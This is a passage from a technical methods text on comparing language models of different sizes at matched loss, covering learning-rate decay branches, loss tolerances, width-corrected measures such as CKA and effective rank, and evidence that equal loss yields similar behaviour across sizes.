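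This error tends to go in one direction. If both sizes follow the same schedule over the same number of tokens, the large network reaches any given loss earlier, at a learning rate at least as high as the small network's at that loss. Subtracting a fixed amount from the loss of every unfinished checkpoint won't fix the error, because the drop in loss from decay varies. Ajroldi and colleagues compared losses before and after decay in networks with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The drop was generally larger with high learning rates and small batches, tended to grow later in training, and was consistently larger in larger networks with the same settings.

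A formula in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) fits part of this pattern:

expected drop = ¼ × (learning rate / batch size) × gradient noise

The noise term measures how much the gradients vary after the optimiser rescales them. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), a related noise model with a single fitted constant predicted loss curves for several schedules, network sizes and training lengths, though on image data. Such estimates help researchers choose which checkpoints to decay, but they aren't enough for the comparison itself, which also requires measuring the structure of the decayed network.

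### Branching a short decay run

Researchers can fix this by giving every checkpoint its own short learning-rate decay. The main run continues at a constant rate, and at chosen points the researcher copies the network and lowers the rate only in the copy. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this design for a language model with 8 billion parameters, with branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Test scores rose quickly after each decay began. The report gives comparability as one reason for the design, since all the branches share the same earlier training. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so its intermediate checkpoints are each at a different point in the decay.

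Using the same decay rule for every model size matters more than the length of the decay. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) gives 20 percent of training as the common choice. Wen and colleagues used 10 percent and got similar final losses with 8 to 12 percent. When a decay began just after a loss spike (a sudden, temporary rise), the final loss was 0.01 to 0.02 nats higher, so Wen and colleagues recommend waiting for the loss to settle or starting from before the spike. With repeated data, the researcher should also start the decay before the held-out loss begins to rise. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, every branch starts from the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

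Both L and S have to be measured at the end of the branch. Belloni and colleagues found that the loss surface around a network becomes more sharply curved during the decay, so the decay changes more than the loss and may well change the structure too. The tokens in the branch also count towards D. Branching takes a lot of compute. Ajroldi and colleagues, who decayed at up to nine points per run, reported that the decay runs used about 79 percent of their total compute. With published checkpoints, branching may not be possible if the developer hasn't released the optimiser's internal state. The researcher can then at least report the learning rate at each matched checkpoint.

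### How close is close enough

No two checkpoints have exactly the same loss, so the researcher needs a tolerance. The tolerance should depend on how quickly the structure measure S changes with the loss:

error in S ≈ slope of S against L × gap in loss

Suppose the share of specialised units in the wide network rises from 6 to 9 percent as its loss falls from 3.2 to 3.0 nats, or 15 percentage points per nat. A gap of 0.01 nats between the two networks' losses then shifts the share by 0.15 points, which hardly matters if the effect of network size is 2 points. A gap of 0.1 nats shifts it by 1.5 points and could account for most of the effect. To keep the error below 0.3 points, the researcher needs losses within 0.02 nats of each other.

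The same calculation applies to the two published BERT models that Chen and colleagues measured. The models' losses differ by 0.008 nats and their substitutability scores by 0.043. For the loss gap to explain the difference in scores, the score would have to change by more than 5 per nat. At that rate, a change of 0.2 nats would cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. The mismatch in loss is therefore only a minor weakness of the comparison.

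The slope can differ greatly along a single curve. Some structures form suddenly, within a few hundredths of a nat, and the tolerance there has to be much tighter. The slope can also become very steep near the entropy floor, because a small change in the total loss is a large change in the reducible part. Suppose S rises by 5 percentage points each time the reducible loss halves. The same gap of 0.01 nats then has very different effects:

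| Reducible loss of the two networks | Difference in S |
|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.99 nats | 0.07 points |
| 0.10 and 0.09 nats | 0.8 points |
| 0.02 and 0.01 nats | 5 points |

In the last row, one network has twice the reducible loss of the other. If that loss comes only from limited data, halving it takes between six and seven times as much text under the refitted scaling law. In experiments on artificial data, the floor is usually known and losses are often this close to it. The researcher can then match the reducible losses by ratio instead of difference.

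For natural language, the floor is too uncertain for this. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same set of losses and got floors of 1.42 and 1.03 nats. At a total loss of 2.5 nats, the reducible part would be 1.08 nats by the first fit and 1.47 by the second. Measuring the slope of S against L directly doesn't require a value for the floor.

Scaling laws aren't precise enough to replace measured losses either. The two formulas had typical errors of 0.017 and 0.006 nats on a network size held out of the fit. Errors of that size are acceptable for planning when to save checkpoints, but they could be a large fraction of a tight tolerance.

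### Interpolation and seeds

Saved checkpoints rarely fall exactly on the target loss. If one has a loss of 3.06 and S = 6.0, and the next has a loss of 2.96 and S = 8.0, a target of 3.00 lies 60 percent of the way between them, so linear interpolation gives S = 7.2. The researcher can test the method by leaving out a checkpoint, estimating its S from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the measurement. If the two disagree, S is changing too unevenly and the run needs more checkpoints.

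The measurements should be interpolated, not the weights, because averaging the weights of two checkpoints from the constant phase can produce a network with a lower loss than either, as the valley experiments showed.

Random variation between runs is a separate problem. Ajroldi and colleagues list the order of the data, the random starting weights and the finite validation set as sources of noise in the loss. A larger validation set reduces only the last. They used one data order and one initialisation seed for most of their own runs, so they can't tell from those runs how much a new seed would change the result. Someone comparing structures needs several seeds per size, and should interpolate within each run before averaging across runs.

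Suppose three large networks have S values of 6.6, 7.2 and 7.8 at the target loss, and three small ones have 5.1, 5.5 and 5.9. The means differ by 1.7, with a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference is probably real. Thirty checkpoints from one large run and thirty from one small run would be weaker evidence, because checkpoints from the same run share the same chance effects.

Choosing the checkpoint whose measured loss is closest to the target also favours checkpoints that measurement error happens to move towards it. The usual protection is to choose the checkpoint on one part of the held-out data and check its loss on another. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) do this for image and tabular classifiers in *Don't stop me now*, selecting checkpoints on validation data and evaluating them on unseen test data.

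### Equal averages with different parts

Even a precise match can hide a difference, because the loss is an average over very different tokens. Suppose 80 percent of the tokens in the held-out text are common and 20 percent are rare:

| | Common tokens | Rare tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Large network | 2.25 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Small network, later checkpoint | 1.95 | 6.00 | 2.76 |

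The first two networks have the same average loss, but the large one predicts rare tokens much better. If it also has more units that respond to rare words, the researcher could report an effect of size that remains after matching loss. The third row is a better test because the small network now predicts rare tokens as well as the large one. If the difference in units disappears, it came from how well each network had learned rare words. If it remains, unequal learning of rare words can't explain it.

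Matching on rare tokens leaves the losses on common tokens unequal, at 1.95 and 2.25 nats. A single run seldom has a checkpoint that matches on both groups, so the researcher should make the comparison twice, matching once on rare tokens and once on common tokens. With many checkpoints, the researcher can also fit S as a function of both group losses and check whether adding model size improves the fit.

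A decayed and an undecayed network with equal average losses may be good at different things, which is another reason to decay every checkpoint. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences about the residents of various cities. In some cities nearly everyone had the same name, while in others the names varied widely. Lowering the learning rate reduced the average loss, mostly by improving predictions for the cities with varied names. On the predictable cities, the network with the lowered rate was slightly worse than one whose rate had stayed constant. The choice of optimiser can also change how well a network predicts common tokens relative to rare ones.

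A few extreme losses can also dominate an average. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers whose validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a small subset of examples had very large losses. Comparing the medians, or the averages without the most extreme tokens, shows whether a match depends on those tokens.

Tokens should be grouped before anyone looks at the structures, for example by how often each token occurs in the training text or by document type. Grouping them by one network's loss would bias the comparison, because that network's chance errors would determine which tokens count as hard.

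### A procedure for matching

These steps add to the basic procedure for a comparison at equal loss:

1. Train at least three seeds per size, all with the same context length.
2. Set aside a large held-out text, divide it into two halves, and define the token groups.
3. Keep the learning rate constant in the main runs. Branch off decay runs at many points, with the same rule for every size, and avoid loss spikes.
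4. Measure L and S at the end of each branch, using the first half of the held-out text for L, and include the branch in the token count.
5. Decide how large an error in S is acceptable, and divide it by the steepest slope of S against L near the target loss to get the tolerance.
6. Interpolate S to the target loss within each run, then compare the sizes using the variation between seeds.
7. Repeat the interpolation with losses from the second half of the text. If S moves by more than the acceptable error, use more held-out text.
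8. Compare the losses group by group. If they differ, match on each group in turn and check whether the size effect remains.

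## Measuring structure in networks of different widths

Even at exactly equal loss, comparing networks of different widths is unreliable if the structure measure S itself depends on width. Many structure measures use a network's internal vectors, which are longer in wider networks. The extra length can change S even when nothing of interest differs, so the comparison can show a size effect that comes only from the measurement.

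### Similarity between representations

Representational similarity is the extent to which two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. A researcher might ask whether wide networks trained from different seeds end up more alike than narrow ones. If two wide networks score higher than two narrow ones at the same loss, that looks like a residual size effect.

The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the vector that each one produces at a chosen layer. The vectors form the rows of two tables, X and Y, with one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes

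CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY compares one unit from each network and is large if the two units rise and fall together across the inputs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating the vectors or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, and the two networks can have different widths.

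CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, because any two units have some small correlation by chance on a finite set of inputs. The formula squares these correlations, so they add up instead of cancelling, and wider networks have more pairs of units. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance score grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Chance correlations also inflate the score when the networks really are similar. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly related sets of random vectors approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the true relationship is.

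Their correction is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input's vector from one network is paired with a random input's vector from the other, and computes CKA again. Repeating this at least 200 times shows which scores arise by chance. The threshold τ is the score that only 5 percent of them exceed, and the corrected score is

corrected CKA = (CKA − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if CKA is below τ.

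Suppose four networks have the same loss. The two narrow ones have a CKA of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20, while the two wide ones have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20, although the raw scores make the wide pair look much more alike.

Gröger and colleagues checked the correction on independent random vectors with 128 to 2,048 dimensions. The raw scores rose with width, while the corrected scores stayed at zero. They also compared pairs of trained image models of several widths on the same 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. The number of images can't explain this increase, because it was the same for every pair.

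### Width or effective dimension

Width may not be the direct cause, however. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after random pairing:

chance CKA = √(PR(X) × PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is a count of the directions that carry most of the variance in a set of vectors. Width doesn't appear in the formula and matters only through PR, which is higher in a wide network if it spreads its activity over more directions.

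For random vectors that vary equally in all d dimensions, the formula gives a chance score of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the results are:

| Width | Participation ratio in the sample | Chance CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 205 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 818 | 0.80 |

This matches the width effect that Gröger and colleagues describe. But a trained network's activations rarely vary equally in all dimensions. If two networks of width 4,096 each have a participation ratio of 30, their chance CKA is 0.03, far below that of the narrowest random vectors in the table. The correlation of 0.88 is compatible with an effect of either width or effective dimension, since wider models in the same family may also have a higher effective dimension.

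The two papers disagree more about what happens after the correction. Both examine the hypothesis that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence came from width and depth. Depth matters because deeper networks have more layer pairs, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

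Shi and colleagues argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself create or reverse a trend. The threshold follows whichever layers have the largest effective dimension, and these need not be the layers that are most similar. They measured how the maximum score changes with model size in four families of language models, using a rank correlation:

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend in corrected CKA |
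|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For Pythia, they preregistered a test, recording the prediction and the decision rule before computing the scores. They predicted that the correction would weaken the trend, but it didn't. The raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063. Their forecasts of the thresholds were more accurate. Using the raw scores and measurements from single models, they predicted the corrected order for 352 of 357 pairs of Pythia comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct. The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is weaker because each family had only three sizes.

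When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider large-scale convergence an open question.

Both groups agree that raw CKA has a chance level above zero, that this level often rises with model size, and that comparisons between sizes have to allow for it. They also agree that this is less of a problem for nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. With n inputs, its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1 percent for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. In Gröger and colleagues' data, its correlation with capability was 0.85 before correction and 0.84 after.

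The permutation test is useful whichever account is right, because it estimates the chance level from the networks' actual vectors. A researcher comparing networks at equal loss should also choose the layers before looking at the scores and use the same preprocessing for all of them. In the BLOOMZ models, the trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 when Shi and colleagues scaled vectors to unit length without first clipping them. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap also reversed, so switching from CKA to that measure doesn't solve the problem.

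### Two definitions of effective rank

Effective rank is a structure measure in its own right, but researchers use the name for several quantities. All of them start from the variance of a network's vectors along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Dividing each variance by the total gives its share, pᵢ. The two main definitions are

entropy form = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

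Both equal r if the variance is spread evenly over r directions, and 1 if it all lies in one direction. Otherwise they differ, because squaring the shares gives high-variance directions more influence.

If a network has five directions with variances 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the total variance are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The entropy of these shares is 1.30, so the entropy form gives exp(1.30) = 3.7. Their squares add up to 0.336, so the participation ratio is 1/0.336 = 3.0.

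Papers use these names inconsistently. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) calls the entropy form the participation ratio. *DiverseDiT++* (2026), a paper on image generators, also uses the entropy form, but computes the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances when the data are centred. *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on making language models narrower, defines effective rank as the number of directions needed to pass 99 percent of the total.

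These choices matter most when a network has many weak directions, as a wide one easily can. Suppose a second network has the same five directions plus 120 more, each with a variance of 0.01. The additional directions together hold 7 percent of the total variance.

| Measure | Five directions | With 120 weak directions added |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Entropy form, from variances | 3.7 | 6.0 |
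| Entropy form, from singular values | 4.6 | 62 |
| Directions for 99 percent of variance | 5 | 108 |

A researcher could report almost no size effect or a twentyfold one, depending on the definition. The participation ratio is the more sensible measure if the weak directions are noise, but it hides any rare features they hold. Reporting two of these measures shows whether a difference lies in the strong directions or the weak ones.

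The number of inputs also limits effective rank. For the evenly spread random vectors in the earlier table, the true participation ratio equals the width, so it rises 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096. With 1,024 inputs, the measured value rises only 4-fold, from 205 to 818. Too few inputs can hide a difference between sizes. The usual check is to double the number of inputs and see whether the rank still rises.

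### Raw rank or rank divided by width

Suppose a network of width 512 and one of width 2,048 both have an effective rank of 40. The raw ranks show no size effect, but dividing them by width gives 7.8 and 2.0 percent, which suggest a large one. The raw rank measures how many directions the network's activity fills, and the ratio measures what share of the available directions that is. Writers who report only the ratio can easily conclude that the larger network wastes its width, when both networks use the same number of directions.

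In most real comparisons, the rank grows with width, but more slowly. The gradient-agreement measure of Zhang and colleagues, also a kind of effective dimension, grew about 2.7-fold while the width grew 6-fold. As a share of width, the measure fell from 0.7 to 0.3 percent, so the same data support both "wider networks use more dimensions" and "wider networks use a smaller fraction of their dimensions".

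Using the slope of log rank against log width avoids having to choose between raw rank and rank as a share of width. If rank is proportional to width raised to a power g, the slope is g, where g = 0 means that the raw rank stays constant as width grows and g = 1 means that the share does. The figures from Zhang and colleagues give g of about 0.56, so rank grows a little faster than the square root of width. The slope can depend on the training method, since Jha and Reagen found faster growth with Muon than with AdamW.

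Another option is to compare each network with itself. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats raw effective dimensions as not directly comparable because the models differ in width and starting values. It divides the effective dimension at each layer by that at the first, so 1.5 means a 50 percent expansion within that model. This works for questions about how vectors change from layer to layer, but it also removes any difference already present at the first layer, which may be the size effect the researcher wanted to measure.

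Width doesn't determine effective rank. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have a width of 4,096, but *DOTResize* reports a much lower effective rank for Mistral in many early layers. Dividing by width doesn't remove that difference. A higher effective rank also doesn't mean a better network. Across 108 trained models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the output matrix was related to performance on tasks but didn't determine it.

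### Counting heads and features

When counting components, we again have to choose whether to compare their number or their share of the total. Xu counted induction heads in five models. A head qualified if its attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions.

| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
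| GPT-2, 124 million | 3 to 6 | 144 | 2.1 to 4.2% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that the number of induction heads doesn't grow in proportion to the total. This fits the table, although the models come from different developers and nobody matched their losses. The two Pythia models make the cleanest comparison. The larger one has far fewer induction heads, but it also has only a third as many heads in total, because its designers used bigger ones. The shares of induction heads are close, at 2.9 and 2.3 percent.

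The count also depends on the threshold, more in some models than in others. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 3 heads pass at 50 times the baseline, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. In OLMoE, the same 4 heads pass at both 50 and 30 times the baseline. A single threshold can therefore make a network with many moderately specialised heads look less structured than one with a few highly specialised ones.

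Counting heads by the effect of removing them measures their function more directly. On artificial sequences, the larger Pythia model predicted the repeated token correctly 4.05 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.25 percent without its top 3 induction heads, 0.05 percent without 6, and zero without all 11. In OLMo, removing 2 heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 percent. Researchers could define circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose removal eliminates, say, 95 percent of an ability. This number is easier to compare across models than a count based on an attention threshold.

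Such a test needs a control with random heads removed from the same layers, and one random draw isn't enough. For the 11-head set in Pythia, Xu tried nine draws. Accuracy after removal ranged from 0.65 to 36 percent, and some random removals greatly improved the model's performance.

Shares can also mislead. Xu reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. But this analysis classified only the top 30 of 144 heads in two of the models and the top 80 of 384 in the third. Both cut-offs are 20.8 percent of the total, so the share couldn't exceed that, and it would be nearly constant if most of the selected heads could be classified. A separate method counts the heads that beat a chance level for each model. It gave 18.1 and 18.5 percent for the two smaller Pythia models, but 4.7, 25.8 and 27.3 percent for the three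 models with 1 billion active parameters. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

Feature counts from sparse autoencoders depend even more on the researcher's choices. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers often treat each direction as a feature, and they choose the dictionary's length before training, which caps the number of features they can find. If they make the dictionary eight times as long as the network is wide, a network of width 512 gets 4,096 entries and one of width 2,048 gets 16,384. A fourfold difference in feature counts may then reflect only that rule.

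A researcher can use the same dictionary size for both networks, but this may represent the wider network less accurately. It's better to train dictionaries of several sizes for each network and compare the feature counts at equal reconstruction error, with the same average number of active features per token. Alternatively, the researcher can write a fixed list of concepts, such as dates or French words, and count how many have a matching feature in each network. This total doesn't depend directly on the dictionary, though a dictionary that is too small can still miss concepts.

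### Measurement noise that grows with size

Some methods measure how a network's output changes when its internal vectors are changed. These measurements can become less precise as the network grows. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models this way, at eight checkpoints each. Xun found a direction in the model's vectors that indicates the value of some variable, added a vector of length 1 along that direction, and measured the effect as the change in the correct answer's score relative to that of its closest competitor.

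To see what counts as a real effect, Xun made edits of the same length at the same place in random directions. The noise floor is the typical size of the effect that these random edits have:

| Pythia model | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.0040 |
| 410 million | 0.0060 |
| 1 billion | 0.0062 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.0118 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0286 |
| 12 billion | 0.0328 |

The floor is eight times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. An effect of 0.01 would be above the floor in the 1-billion-parameter model but below it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The largest average effect in any model at any checkpoint was 0.016, which is above the floor for the four smaller models but below it for the two largest. In a comparison at equal loss, a researcher could find the effect in a small network, fail to find it in a large one, and conclude that the large network lacks the structure.

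Testing more examples may not solve this. If the noise came only from the choice of examples, lowering the largest model's floor to the smallest model's would take about 68 times as many. But random edits can also have real effects on the output, and those don't average out. The researcher should at least report the floor for every size and describe an effect below it as undetected instead of absent.

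An edit of fixed length also differs in relative size from one network to another. During training, the typical strength of the 12-billion-parameter model's vectors along the chosen direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length 1 was 26 times the typical strength at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Scaling each edit to the network's own typical strength makes the edits more comparable. The researcher then has to scale the random edits in the same way and measure the noise floor again.

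### Controls for width

Three controls catch many of these problems, and each removes something different.

**Random-weight networks.** The researcher measures S on untrained networks of each width, using the same inputs. Any difference between sizes at this point can't come from learning. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA still rose with width. Untrained values aren't always low, so subtracting them from the trained ones can be misleading. In the Pythia models Xu examined, the effective rank of first-layer heads fell from about 60 to between 2 and 30 during training. It's clearer to plot S for each size from the first checkpoint onwards, which shows any difference present at the start.

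**Permuted data.** For similarity scores, the researcher shuffles the inputs of one network as described above. Neighbouring tokens in a document aren't independent, so the researcher should shuffle whole documents rather than individual tokens. If the final score is a maximum over layers, the researcher has to apply the same shuffle to every layer and recompute the maximum for each shuffle.

To get a reference value for effective rank, the researcher can shuffle each unit's values across inputs separately. This preserves how much each unit varies but breaks the correlations between units, so the result is the effective rank the network would have if its units varied independently. Shuffling whole rows would leave effective rank unchanged, because the variances don't depend on the order of the inputs. Dividing the measured rank by this reference is often better than dividing by width, since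 it accounts for the number of inputs and for units that hardly vary.

**Projection to a fixed dimension.** The researcher reduces every network's vectors to the same number of dimensions, no more than the width of the narrowest network, and then computes the measure. Shi and colleagues' formula implies that with 128 principal components and 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is at most 128/1,023, or about 0.13, at any width. Gröger and colleagues found that SVCCA, an older similarity score that starts with this kind of projection, was largely insensitive to width.

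Projection limits the chance level but does not make it equal across networks, so it works best with permutation. It also discards weaker directions. The first 128 components might hold 99 percent of the variance in a narrow network and 80 percent in a wide one, and the missing 20 percent could contain the structure that only the wide network has. If a size effect disappears at 128 dimensions, the researcher should repeat the projection with more dimensions, up to the full width of the narrowest network, and check the permutation-corrected score without projection. If the effect remains in that score but not in the projected ones, it probably lies in the directions that projection removed.

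## Evidence that equal loss brings equal behaviour across sizes

The best-known comparisons of networks at equal loss are of behaviour, meaning predictions and test scores, rather than internal structure. Behaviour is easier to compare across sizes because a probability or test score means the same thing at any width. Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 found that networks of different sizes behave much alike once their losses match. Only one of the three also examined the networks' internal structure.

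### Predictions for single tokens

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models used the same tokeniser and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique, but their batch sizes and learning rates differed. Xia and colleagues measured the perplexity of 18 to 36 checkpoints per model on held-out text.

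Equal average perplexity could still hide different predictions, so they also followed individual tokens. They took 102,350 tokens from books, each with its preceding context, and recorded the perplexity of each token at every checkpoint. For each token, they fitted a straight line:

perplexity at checkpoint i / perplexity at starting checkpoint j = α + β × (i − j)

The slope β determined how they sorted the token:

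| Trend | Criterion | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Downward | β below zero, p-value below 0.05 | Still learning |
| Upward | β above zero, p-value below 0.05 | Forgetting |
| Stagnated | Neither of these, with first and last values within 5 percent of the average | Already learned |

Tokens that stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10 percent of training also stagnated in the larger models. These tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that stagnated in the largest model were often still improving in the smaller ones. Tokens that got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model also got worse at first in larger models, but then improved.

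When Xia and colleagues plotted these groups against validation perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. At the same perplexity, a small model near the end of training and a large model earlier in training made similar predictions for the same tokens.

The one exception was the group of tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse. That model's curve kept rising, while the larger models' curves overlapped, rising and then falling. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that models at equal perplexity can differ in edge cases. Selection may explain part of the difference, because choosing tokens by one model's trajectory also picks out tokens on which that model got worse by chance, and other models don't share its chance errors. When Xia and colleagues used other models to choose the tokens, the model used for selection was again the one that differed from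 the rest.

A more serious limit is that only about 60 percent of tokens met any of the three criteria. The rest fluctuated too much to meet any, and their average trends differed between model sizes. A difference between sizes at equal perplexity could easily go unnoticed among these tokens.

### Texts that small models prefer

Xia and colleagues also looked for texts on which small and large models disagree. This was harder than they expected. Larger models had lower perplexity even on sequences of random tokens and on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

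They then generated texts by subtracting one model's probabilities from another's. At each position, they took the probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model, subtracted those from the 30-billion-parameter model, dropped any negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to one:

| Possible next token | Small model | Large model | Difference | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
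| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

In this made-up example, both models think A is the most likely token, but the method never chooses it.

The resulting texts were grammatical but odd. One continued "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great". Perplexity on these texts rose with model size, even among models that weren't used to generate them. The GPT-Neo models, which another developer trained on different data, showed the same trend.

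Models with the same validation perplexity had different perplexities on texts generated by subtracting a large model's probabilities from a small model's, or the reverse. Their perplexities largely matched on texts generated by either model alone or by adding the two models' probabilities. Models of different sizes therefore have similar but not identical distributions at equal validation perplexity. The experiment doesn't show how common such differences are in ordinary text, because the subtraction was designed to find them.

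### Test scores

Xia and colleagues also tested the OPT checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt contained two solved examples, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

Average accuracy over 74 tasks followed nearly the same curve for all model sizes when plotted against validation perplexity. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of tokens, while smaller ones were usually more accurate after the same amount of compute. These results are what we would expect if accuracy depends on loss alone. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more, and the average can hide a task on which size matters.

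Du and colleagues tested this more broadly, using three long training runs and 28 shorter ones, which covered models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Du and colleagues used 12 tests, which came in pairs, one in English and one in Chinese. For the three long runs, they computed the rank correlation between training loss and score. A value of −1 means checkpoints with lower loss always had higher scores.

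| Type of test | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA, −0.996 | NLPCC-KBQA, −0.984 |
| Likely continuation of an event | HellaSwag, −0.996 | ClozeT, −0.986 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, −0.977 | C3, −0.988 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, −0.978 | CLUEWSC, −0.947 |
| Examination questions | MMLU, −0.804 | C-Eval, −0.831 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K, −0.975 | GSM8K-Chinese, −0.948 |

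MMLU questions have four options, and all three models stayed near 25 percent, the score for guessing, until their loss fell to about 2.2 and scores began to rise. While every checkpoint is guessing, the order of the scores is mostly noise. This weakens the correlation, so the low value for MMLU doesn't indicate an effect of size. Scores on C-Eval and the two mathematical tests began to rise at about the same loss.

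A strong correlation doesn't rule out an effect of size either. Suppose scores range evenly over 40 percentage points, and a large model scores 2 points higher than a small one at every loss. The linear correlation between loss and score across both models would still be about −0.996. The points for different sizes visibly fall on one curve, which is better evidence. A more direct test would fit the score as a function of loss and check whether adding model size improves the fit.

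On the four harder tests, the evidence comes from only three models. The 28 shorter runs all ended with scores close to guessing, so their agreement on these tests is weak evidence that equal loss brings equal behaviour. Similarly, a researcher comparing structure will find no size effect if the structure hasn't formed in any network by the matched loss, even if an effect would appear later.

Du and colleagues disagree with Xia and colleagues about how suddenly abilities appear. Xia and colleagues observed that models gradually assign higher probability to correct answers. Du and colleagues object that the probability of wrong answers can rise at the same time, so the model may not be getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still found a loss threshold of 2.2 when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct option relative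 to guessing. In both studies, however, models of different sizes improve at about the same loss.

Du and colleagues state their result only for models that share a training corpus, a tokeniser and an architecture. The Pythia and LLaMA families each roughly meet this condition, and within each family different sizes again fell on one curve, apart from the early LLaMA outliers. The result also applies only to models that are prompted without further training. Liu and others had already found that models with equal pretraining loss can differ after fine-tuning (additional training on a specific task).

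### Predicting one loss from another

Newer studies often replace test accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, which changes more smoothly. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. Every run finished its learning-rate decay, so the results avoid the problem of comparing checkpoints at different learning rates. For models trained on the same data, one formula described the relationship:

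test loss ≈ K × (training loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ is the minimum training loss, E₁ is the minimum test loss reachable by training on this data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or tokens. For example, if K = 1.2, κ = 1, E₀ = 1.8 and E₁ = 2.0, every model with a training loss of 3.0 has a predicted test loss of 3.44, whatever its size. If size had a large effect of its own, models of different sizes would fall on separate curves.

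Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *LLMs on the Line*, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one factor at a time and checked whether the curve moved. Changing the width, depth, context length or usual optimiser settings had no visible effect, but changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. They trained each model on at most about 20 tokens per parameter. Du and colleagues trained the smallest of their three main models on 2,000, so the evidence isn't limited to short training runs.

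Even a different architecture had little effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which summarises earlier text in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens:

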